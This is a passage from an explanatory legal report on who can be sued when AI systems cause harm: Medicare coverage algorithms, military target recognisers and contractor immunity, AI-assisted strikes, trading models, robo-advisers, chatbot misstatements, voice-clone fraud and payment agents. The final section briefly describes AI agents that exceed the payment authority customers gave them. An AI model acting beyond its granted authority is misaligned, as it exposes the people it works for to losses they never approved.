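The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide federal health cover for older people. Federal law displaces most state regulation of these plans, so in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, including those for unjust enrichment and bad faith under state insurance law. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge could compare that promise with what the company did, without deciding what Medicare should cover or applying a state's rules for insurers.

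He also excused the claimants from completing Medicare's lengthy appeals process. They had alleged that appeals were futile because UnitedHealth kept issuing new denials, and that elderly patients could suffer irreparable harm while they waited.

The complaint's best-known figure is a 90% error rate for nH Predict, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. The figure has the same kind of flaw as the TruDi count, because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and they may be the ones with the strongest cases. The surviving claims don't depend on this figure. The claimants have to prove that software made decisions that UnitedHealth had promised to leave to clinicians, and that a clinician would probably have approved more care.

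People insured through a private employer often have a weaker claim when their health plan refuses to cover treatment. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), two patients said that such refusals had injured them. The Supreme Court held that the federal law on employee benefits displaced their state-law claims. Patients in this position can generally recover the benefit the plan owed them, but not compensation for injuries the refusal caused.

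## Defence claims against governments and contractors

Suppose a drone's target recogniser labels an American supply truck as an enemy vehicle, an operator fires, and a soldier in the truck loses a leg. His lawyer may be able to prove that the software was poor and that somebody should have noticed, but must first find a defendant the soldier can legally sue. States are immune from claims unless they consent to them, and the companies that arm them sometimes share that immunity.

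### When claimants can sue the US government

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 (FTCA), which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be. The claimant must first file a claim with the responsible agency, normally within two years. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. Strict liability is not available either. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), people in North Carolina claimed that a sonic boom from military planes had damaged their property, but they lost because they could not show negligence.

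The government keeps its immunity in several situations, three of which matter for weapons:

- **Discretionary functions.** The government is immune for decisions that involve a judgement about policy, even a bad one.
- **Combatant activities.** It is immune for claims arising from the combatant activities of its forces in time of war.
- **Foreign countries.** It is immune for injuries suffered abroad. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the place of injury decides this, so it does not help that a programmer in Virginia made the mistake.

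*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limits the discretionary function exception. A baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim continue because an official has no discretion to ignore a specific binding rule. The exception therefore does not cover skipping a test that a military regulation required, although it does cover policy judgements such as choosing a faster target recogniser over a more accurate one.

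Service members face a further bar, which the Supreme Court itself created in *Feres v. United States* (1950). One soldier had died in a barracks fire, and army surgeons had left a towel inside another. The Court held that the government is not liable under the FTCA for injuries that arise from military service, partly because soldiers and their families receive benefits without proving fault. Critics have attacked the rule for decades, but Congress has made only one substantial exception, a 2019 law that lets service members ask the military to compensate them for negligent treatment at its hospitals. That could cover a misread scan but not an injury from a misdirected weapon. *When You Are Injured on Active Duty* (Wright, 2026) advises that injured service members can't sue the government but may be able to sue a contractor.

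### The airliner that the Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computer system that tracks aircraft and helps the crew attack them. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending towards them. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and had correctly shown the plane climbing, and it blamed the crew's mistakes under stress. Although Aegis did not learn from data, the case is the closest precedent for a claim over a machine learning system that identifies targets.

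Relatives of some of the victims sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected every claim. It held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as "time of war" although Congress had not declared one, so the combatant activities exception protected the government whether the crew had fired carelessly or on purpose. The exception's wording did not cover the companies, but the court protected them too. It reasoned that armed forces owe no duty of care to the people they fire on in combat, even by mistake, and that allowing a claim against the manufacturer would indirectly impose such a duty.

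Iran sued the United States before the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States did not admit liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

### The contractor's defence

A contractor's main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, because water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government is immune for its own choice of design, and that making the manufacturer pay for following that choice would undermine it. The manufacturer would also pass the cost back to the government in its prices. State law therefore gives way if the contractor proves three things:

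1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Without the third condition, a supplier would do better by keeping quiet about a danger than by reporting it.

The defence generally fails if the government ordered a stock model or if the specification did not address the feature that caused the harm. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can provide that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

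That example is a problem for developers of machine learning systems. A specification may demand 95% accuracy on a set of test images, but no official specified the learned weights that produce the result. A developer can answer that the military also approved the training images, the alert threshold and the finished model, but this defence is good only if officials actually examined them. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, the Fifth Circuit held that rubber-stamping the contractor's drawings is not approval.

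### Hencely v. Fluor

The most important recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor provided services at Bagram Airfield, a U.S. base in Afghanistan. The military required it to hire as many Afghans as possible under a policy called "Afghan First". The Army cleared one of these hires, Ahmad Nayeb, to work in the vehicle yard despite knowing that he had once been involved with the Taliban.

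On Veterans Day in 2016, Nayeb walked towards a crowd at a five-kilometre race wearing a suicide vest. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb detonated the bomb. It killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb and keep them in constant view outside their work sites. The Army's investigators found that Fluor had instead relied on a sign-out sheet run by another Afghan employee, so nobody missed Nayeb for nearly an hour. Fluor had also lent him tools that he didn't need for his job, and he used them to make the bomb.

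Hencely sued Fluor in South Carolina for negligence. The Fourth Circuit held that federal law barred the claim because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone, even if it had disobeyed its instructions. In April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government directed the conduct that caused the harm. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave them unsupervised. Thomas also rejected the argument that the Constitution's war powers bar such suits by implication, citing an 1804 case in which a naval captain had to pay for wrongly seizing a Danish ship. Congress can give contractors more protection by statute, as it has for atomic weapons testing.

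In dissent, Justice Alito argued that the Constitution gives authority over war entirely to the federal government and leaves no room for state tort law. He also warned that a jury may have to judge a strategic decision, because Fluor plans to blame the Army for admitting a former Taliban member, and that lawyers may question commanders and demand secret documents. Because Hencely was injured in Afghanistan, he added, South Carolina's rules might require the court to apply Afghan law, whose civil code covers fault in a single sentence.

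The practical warning about courts judging military decisions is stronger for weapons than it was for Fluor. The Fourth Circuit had accepted that a court could decide Hencely's claim without judging whether the military acted reasonably. A claim over a target recogniser will often raise the question of why an officer trusted its label. The majority allowed for such cases, because a contractor can still be protected if the military itself decided on the conduct at issue.

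*Hencely* also weakens the part of *Koohi* that protected the makers of Aegis, since the Court refused to bar claims against contractors merely because they arise from combat. A manufacturer could still argue that the decision to fire was the military's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the ruling overturned the tests that several appeals courts had used, and Congress could now widen or narrow the protection. Congress might protect contractors that followed specific commands but not those that used their own discretion. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without finding Fluor liable.

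### One target recogniser, three versions

In this invented example, a soldier serving abroad loses his leg after a recogniser labels his snow-covered truck hostile with a confidence of 0.87, above the Army's threshold of 0.80. *Feres* bars a claim against the government, so he sues the company that developed the recogniser.

In one version of the facts, the Army chose desert training images and the 0.80 threshold. The company reported that the model mislabelled 12 of every 100 friendly trucks in snow, and the Army accepted the risk because it expected to fight in the desert. On these facts, the soldier will probably lose even if his expert can show that a safer design existed. He would have a much better chance if the Army had specified only an overall accuracy and left the rest to the company, as in the air conditioner example.

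If instead the company's own tests had shown the same 12 errors but it had told the Army there were 3, it could not satisfy the third condition unless the Army had found the problem in its own trials. The soldier would still have to prove that an honest report would have changed something, for example that the Army would have kept the system out of service in winter. The condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that never tested its model in snow would have had nothing to disclose. The soldier would then have to argue that the specification required such a test, or that it was too vague to count as precise.

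In the last version, the Army approves a model that mislabels 3 trucks in 100. The company then installs an update that nobody ordered or authorised, and the rate rises to 12 in 100. The updated model does not conform to what the Army approved. If the update only added errors, there is a 75% chance (9 in 12) that it caused this mislabelling. The company's best argument would rest on a contract term that allows "routine improvements". *Hencely* does not settle how specific the government's permission must be, but a general permission to update looks more like the air conditioner, whose design the government left to the manufacturer, than the helicopter hatch, whose design it approved.

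| Version | Precise specification approved? | Equipment conformed? | Known danger disclosed? | Is the company protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built to the approved specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Weakness concealed | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless the Army already knew |
| Updated without approval | Yes, but for the old model | No | Not for the new errors | Probably not |

If an enemy agent had fixed a patterned sheet to the truck's roof so that the model would misidentify the truck (an evasion attack), the company would call this a superseding cause, but deception by an enemy is foreseeable in war. In *Hencely*, the claim against Fluor survived even though the enemy set off the bomb, but the Court ruled only on preemption.

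Causation becomes harder to prove. If the pattern would have fooled the model on sand as easily as in snow, the weakness in snow that the company concealed did not cause the injury. The soldier would need evidence that the company had also hidden a weakness to such patterns. A claim based on an unapproved update would fail on causation if the old version also misread the truck with the sheet on it. The company that built to the approved specification stays protected if it told the Army about the weakness and the Army accepted that weakness.

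If the enemy had instead tampered with the model file before delivery, *Boyle* would not protect the company, because the file would no longer match what the Army had approved.

### Soldiers, bystanders and foreign civilians

Even when *Boyle* does not protect the contractor, the state secrets privilege may end a service member's case. The privilege belongs to the government, which can assert it in a lawsuit between private parties. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Families sued the makers of Phalanx, an automatic gun that should have shot the missiles down. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), the Fifth Circuit dismissed the case because a trial would probably have revealed military secrets about how the weapon worked. A claimant should therefore look for a defect they can prove with unclassified material, such as an invoice showing that an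 update went out without approval.

Civilians injured inside the United States are in the best position to sue. If an armed drone in Arizona mistakes a rancher's van for a practice target and injures the rancher, *Feres* and the foreign-country exception don't apply, and neither does the combatant-activities exception, because domestic training is not combat. The rancher can sue the government under the FTCA and the developer under state law. The government's main defence would be the discretionary function exception, which covers officials' decisions about how much testing to fund but not a technician's mistake in loading the wrong software version. Secrecy can still keep evidence from claimants. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold the accident report from the widows of three civilians killed when a bomber crashed during a test of secret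 equipment.

Foreign civilians harmed abroad have almost no claim against the US government. The foreign-country exception usually bars their claims, and the combatant activities exception often applies as well. The Foreign Claims Act lets the military pay for some damage overseas, but not for damage caused by combat. Judges may also refuse to hear a case under the political question doctrine, which leaves certain decisions to the president and Congress. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), the family of two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. A federal appeals court in Washington declined to review the decision to fire. *Koohi* had taken a broader view of what courts can decide, but the families in that case still lost.

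Suits against contractors are more promising. In November 2024, after 16 years of litigation, a jury in Virginia awarded $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, in a suit against CACI, a company that had supplied interrogators. CACI appealed. A foreign claimant alleging a design defect would still have to overcome the *Boyle* defence, and a court might apply the law of the country where the strike happened. In *Hencely*, Justice Thomas did not see this as a problem, because American judges have long applied foreign law.

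The rules for suing the government can also depend on where the death occurred. A death on the high seas does not happen in a foreign country, and maritime law has its own statutes for suing the government. In January 2026, the families of two Trinidadian men killed in a boat strike filed *Burnley v. United States* in Boston. GBH's *Families of 2 men killed in boat strike sue Trump administration* (2026) reports that the case is thought to be the first wrongful death suit over American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. The suit challenges the legality of the strikes, not the performance of any AI system.

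### Strikes that may have involved AI

No lawsuit over an AI-assisted strike is known to have reached a court docket in the United States. The available evidence suggests several reasons.

Victims' families may be unable to find out whether AI was involved in a strike. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A US official said that month that machine learning had helped to identify targets for that night's strikes, through a programme called Project Maven. When Airwars investigated the death in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had played any part, and then said there was no way of knowing. The military had sent a letter of condolence, but the family says it never received any money. Airwars also reports that the agency running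 Maven has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. Those labels would be among the first records to request if a lawsuit reached disclosure.

Another Maven case did not go beyond the military's own procedures. In 2019 the software detected a vehicle during a raid in Syria, and a commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a farm worker lost his right arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarises reporting by Airwars and The Intercept.

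The deadliest known example is the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. By Iran's count, it killed 168 people, including 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed.

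Whom the families could blame depends on the cause. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an analysis that points to outdated data in Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and finds that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part. The platform includes Anthropic's model Claude, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know what role Claude had played. If the military supplied old images, it was probably the careless party, but it is immune. To succeed against a supplier, the families would have to show a fault in the product, such as a failure to warn users about the age of an image. Whether *Boyle* protected the supplier would then depend on whether the military had specified how the platform should treat old data.

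Iran's vice president for legal affairs said in November that Iran had begun legal action over the strike, with some suits filed in the United States and four European countries and others being registered. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Iranian state television for this statement and does not name any court or company. Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) reported on 30 November that a civil court in Tehran had also held its first hearing on the strike.

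European courts would probably dismiss claims against the United States itself. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that states are immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in an armed conflict, even when the claimants allege serious war crimes. The same immunity would be an obstacle if the families tried to enforce a Tehran court's judgment against the United States abroad. That immunity does not cover a private company as such.

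### English law and Smith v Ministry of Defence

British soldiers can sue their own government because Parliament removed the bar on such claims in 1987. The main limit is combat immunity, under which nobody owes a duty of care for what happens in battle. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), a soldier lost a claim for hearing damage he suffered in the Gulf War, when his sergeant fired a howitzer while the soldier was in front of it.

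*Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) concerned an error similar to those made by target-recognition systems. In Iraq in 2003, the crew of a British tank mistook another British tank for the enemy and fired on it, killing two men. Claimants argued that the ministry should have fitted equipment for identifying friendly vehicles and trained crews better before the war. Other families, of soldiers killed by roadside bombs, complained that the army had sent the soldiers out in lightly armoured Land Rovers.

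By four votes to three, the UK Supreme Court allowed the negligence claims to go to trial. It held that combat immunity does not extend to buying equipment and training soldiers long before a battle. The majority warned trial judges not to impose unrealistic duties on the armed forces, and said that claims are weaker the closer they come to high-level policy or the battlefield. The dissenting judges feared that lawyers would reargue the conduct of wars in court, a concern similar to Justice Alito's in *Hencely*.

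If the injured soldier with the snow-covered truck were British, he could therefore sue the ministry for failing to test the recogniser in snow before deploying it, but not over the operator's decision to fire. The ministry could answer that it had little money for testing and chose to spend it elsewhere, which is the kind of policy decision the majority had in mind. Since the Overseas Operations Act of 2021, judges also cannot extend the time for such claims beyond six years, or a year after he learned of the ministry's part in his injury if that is later. An American soldier would have no claim against his government on the same facts.

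English law has no settled equivalent of the *Boyle* defence for developers, though a developer that followed its customer's instructions can use that as evidence of reasonable care. Foreign civilians face a separate rule, Crown act of state. In *Rahmatullah v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that judges cannot award tort damages for certain acts that the government authorised as part of military operations abroad.

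### Indemnities and the SAFETY Act

Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices after *Hencely*. They can ask for an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets the US government promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks when insurance does not. An indemnity gives the injured person no new claim, but with one, a small software company could pay a large judgment.

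Contractors that want the government to cover their liability need a written promise of reimbursement. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, paid $180 million to settle claims by veterans who said it had made them ill. Two of the companies sought reimbursement from the government, which had ordered the product and specified its contents. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected their claim because nothing in the contracts promised reimbursement. The *Feres* doctrine, which bars service members from suing the government for injuries incident to their service, also limits contractors' claims. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), the Court held that a manufacturer sued by an injured military pilot could not recover its losses from the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), even if the government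 was partly at fault.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when sellers feared ruinous claims if their products failed to stop another attack. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product after reviewing it, which caps the seller's liability at an agreed amount of insurance and rules out punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies. A claimant can defeat that presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave the department information.

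The Act applies only to claims that arise from an act of terrorism, which generally has to cause harm in the United States, so it would not protect the company in the soldier's case. It could protect the developer of a machine learning system that screens people for weapons at a stadium. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system misses a bomb, the victims lose $200 million, and the agreed insurance is $50 million. The victims can recover at most a quarter of their losses from the developer. Under the department's rules, they can't sue the stadium for the technology's failure, but they can sue it for its own mistakes, such as leaving a gate unguarded.

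## Finance claims over trading, advice and payments

Banks and fund managers rarely have immunity, and most can afford to pay damages. The difficulty is usually that a bad trade or a misdirected payment causes pure economic loss, which ordinary negligence and product liability seldom cover and the new EU directive excludes. Claimants rely instead on a contract, a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to put a client's interests first), a careless statement they acted on, or a statute that allocates the loss.

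### Contracts between trading programs

When two trading programs trade at an absurd price with no human involved, the losing party may be able to cancel the trade, depending partly on what the other side knew. It isn't obvious whose knowledge counts then. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a mistake by Quoine's staff cut off a program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and most of the orders on the platform disappeared. The platform then wrongly treated two customers as unable to cover their loans and began buying ether with their bitcoin. B2C2's program had a fallback price for when there were too few orders, set at 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed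 the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can cancel a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew it. The majority looked at the knowledge of the person who had programmed B2C2's software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the doctrine applies if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The court considers the whole period from programming to the trade. The doctrine therefore also applies, according to *Algorithmic Contracts*, to a trader who notices the other side's possible mistake later and leaves the program running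 to exploit it.

B2C2's programmer had not contemplated such a mistake, so Quoine lost by four judges to one. However, the court rejected an earlier finding that Quoine held its customers' coins on trust, and it left the amount of damages to be decided later. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

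The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and a person had chosen the 10-bitcoin price. Nobody chooses each price that a machine learning model quotes. A court applying the majority's test to such a model would have to examine what the firm learned from testing and monitoring it. If tests showed that the model quoted extreme prices whenever an exchange's data failed, and the firm kept the model because this was profitable, the other side could probably prove knowledge. If nobody had seen the behaviour before, the firm would probably keep its windfall. Lord Mance's test fits learned systems better because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the trade, but it would also make trades less final for everyone who has already relied on them.

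### A fund manager's promises about its AI

An investor who loses money on an AI-run fund usually has a contract with the manager. In *Tyndaris v VWM*, the fund manager Tyndaris used a system called K1 to trade for VWM, the company of Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. K1 analysed news and social media to measure investor sentiment and predict movements in US stock futures. It began trading in late 2017 and lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018.

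Tyndaris sued VWM in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million. VWM alleged that Tyndaris had exaggerated what the AI system K1 could do and how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested it. Tyndaris denied this. The parties settled before trial, so the case sets no standard for running an AI fund.

VWM's approach is still a useful model, because a claim about what the manager promised does not require explaining why the system made a particular trade. If Tyndaris had described tests that never happened, VWM could have proved that from emails and test records. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 in English law, once a claimant shows that a false statement led it to sign the contract and caused a loss, the other party must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A prediction of good returns is harder to challenge, because an honest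 forecast can turn out wrong.

### Unauthorised changes to models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm with more than $60 billion under management, uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for clients. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* describes how the firm first kept its live model code in a secure file that only engineers could update, but let staff read and change a database holding the parameters (adjustable settings) of some models. Employees had pointed out this weakness by March 2019, but the firm took more than four years to fix it.

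FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee, alleging that he secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay. The first alleged change came about 32 months after the warning. According to Investment Executive, the changes caused some clients' investments to underperform by $165 million.

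In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with Two Sigma. It charged the firm with breaching its fiduciary duties by failing to address the known weakness. It also charged the firm with supervisory failures and a separate violation of a whistleblower rule. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the $165 million during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

This closely resembles an attack on a machine learning system. Somebody changed the numbers that determined the models' output, and the models kept making decisions that looked normal. An outsider could cause the same kind of loss by altering a neural network's weights. The evidence of carelessness was also strong, because the firm knew of the weakness and could have fixed it with ordinary access controls.

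The SEC's order would not decide a client's lawsuit, though. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), and because it settled, no court tested them at trial. The SEC can also punish a breach of duty without proving what each client lost. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients cannot sue for damages under the federal statute that imposes the duty. They can only cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid under it. To recover more, a client would have to sue under the contract or state law and prove the loss.

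To calculate that loss, an expert would rerun the client's trades with the original parameters. In this invented example, three clients each invested $1 million:

| Client | Actual result | Result with the original model | Recoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lost $40,000 | Lost $10,000 | $30,000 |
| B | Gained $50,000 | Gained $80,000 | $30,000 |
| C | Lost $60,000 | Lost $90,000 | None |

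Client B has a claim despite making money, whereas client C lost money but has no claim. The calculation assumes that the firm would have followed the original model. The firm could dispute this if managers often overrode the model's decisions.

### Automated investment advice

A robo-adviser is software that asks clients about their goals and finances, then recommends or manages a portfolio. In the United States, a firm that offers one as a registered investment adviser owes clients the same fiduciary duty as a human adviser. In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over robo-adviser portfolios that kept part of clients' money in cash. Schwab profited from the cash, and its own analysis had shown that holding so much would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. The SEC's case concerned an undisclosed conflict of interest, which is easier to prove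 than a poor prediction.

British rules require a firm to make sure its personal investment advice suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets private individuals sue for losses caused by breaches of many of these rules without having to establish a duty of care in negligence. The broader Consumer Duty, under which firms must aim for good outcomes for retail customers, gives no such right. A client can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order compensation up to a limit.

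A loss alone does not show that the advice was unsuitable. Suppose a woman tells a robo-adviser that she will need her £100,000 savings for a house within a year. It puts 90% in shares and the rest in cash, then shares fall by 20%, and she loses £18,000. If suitable advice would have been to put only 10% in shares, she would have lost £2,000 anyway, so her claim is worth £16,000. If she had told the software that she wanted to invest for 20 years, she would probably have no claim.

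### Wrong answers from chatbots

Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may have a claim for negligent misstatement, the main exception to the rule against recovering pure economic loss. The exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy, relied on the favourable reply and lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The House of Lords held that a person who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to someone who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility". Many American states have a similar rule for businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide a limited group of people in a transaction.

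In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page of the website correctly stated that the airline did not give refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

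A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning also applies to a bank whose chatbot wrongly tells a saver that she can close an account early for free. If she closes it and has to pay a £900 charge, she can claim that amount, provided that the correct answer would have led her to wait.

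*Moffatt* is less useful against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer usually doesn't know how a user will act on an answer. The developer will also rely on a warning that answers may be wrong. A bank might also rely on one, but British courts can disregard an unfair disclaimer, and a general warning looks weak when the bank invites customers to use the chatbot instead of calling staff.

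### A cloned voice passes the bank's check

In an invented example, a criminal steals a customer's banking password and clones her voice from an online video. The bank's app asks customers to read a sentence aloud before they pay someone new, and a machine learning system compares the voice with an earlier recording. The system accepts the clone, and the bank sends 120,000 dollars or pounds to the criminal. Who bears the loss depends mainly on where the account is and whether it belongs to a business or a consumer.

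In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every state has adopted, covers most electronic payments by businesses. The bank normally has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. But the business bears the loss if it and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed that procedure in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable, considering the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures similar banks used.

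The First Circuit applied this test in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012). In May 2009, criminals used stolen login details to take about $589,000 from a Maine construction company in six payments. The bank blocked or recovered about $243,000 of this. Its risk software gave one payment a score of 790, when the company's payments normally scored between 10 and 214, but nobody at the bank acted on the score. The bank also asked the same security questions for every payment over $1, which gave malware more chances to record the answers. The court held that the security procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable, and the bank later paid the rest of the loss in a settlement.

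*Patco* suggests that a bank cannot rely on owning good fraud software if it ignores the results. In the voice case, the customer could argue that the danger was well known, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had defeated voiceprints as a form of identification. The number of attempts also matters, because a check that rejects 70% of clones but allows five independent attempts gives a criminal an 83% chance of getting through. The bank's best answer would be that the voice check was only one layer, alongside the password and a fraud score that somebody reviewed.

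Even if the procedure was reasonable, the business can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the criminal did not get help or information from anyone or anything under the business's control. The business might be able to prove this if the criminal took a voice from a conference organiser's video, but not if the criminal took a password from the finance director's laptop, even if she had been careful.

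The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives individuals more protection. If a customer tells her bank within two business days of learning that her password was stolen, she loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, and she can lose more if she doesn't report the payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and she does not need to show that the bank's voice check was inadequate. She cannot sign away her rights under the Act.

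The Act's coverage depends on how the criminal moved the money. The Act excludes bank-to-bank wire transfers and some one-off transfers arranged by phone. If the criminal had used the cloned voice to persuade an employee over the phone, the customer might have to rely on Article 4A instead. Her lawyer should therefore find out which payment system the bank used.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a British consumer for an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss in some cases, and more if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The £85,000 limit on Britain's newer reimbursement scheme does not apply when a criminal, rather than the customer, made the payment.

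A fraudster can use a cloned voice to deceive a customer into sending money herself, for example by making her think that her daughter is calling from a police station. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally owes its customer no duty to refuse payments that she has clearly authorised, even if a criminal deceived her. Mrs Philipp and her husband had sent £700,000 abroad. Since October 2024, a reimbursement scheme has required banks to repay many victims of such fraud for payments within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Banks can refuse reimbursement if the victim was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable and this affected her ability to protect herself.

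| Account holder | Criminal makes the payment of 120,000 | Customer is tricked into making it |
|---|---|---|
| American business | The bank pays, unless it followed a commercially reasonable procedure and no exception applies | The business usually bears the loss |
| American consumer | The customer normally loses up to $50 if she reports the stolen password quickly | The customer usually has no federal right to a refund |
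| British consumer | The bank refunds everything, or all but £35 | The banks refund up to £85,000, leaving her at least £35,000 short |

Under each of these rules, the result depends more on who gave the instruction than on how well the AI performed. Two customers deceived by the same cloned voice may therefore recover very different amounts.

### When the customer's own AI agent moves the money

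Payment law distinguishes between payments made by a customer and payments made by a thief, and payments made by an AI agent fit neither category well. For example, if a customer tells an agent to pay her electricity bill and it sends $5,000 to the wrong company, she authorised the agent to make a payment but did not authorise the one it made.

By September 2026, JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* made customers responsible for an agent's errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". The terms require agents to identify themselves and allow the bank to block them. They also preserve the bank's legal obligations to clients, so customers keep any right to a refund that a statute guarantees. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that in October the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it would block outside agents because they were too risky. The bank still allows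 customers to share data through approved open banking services.

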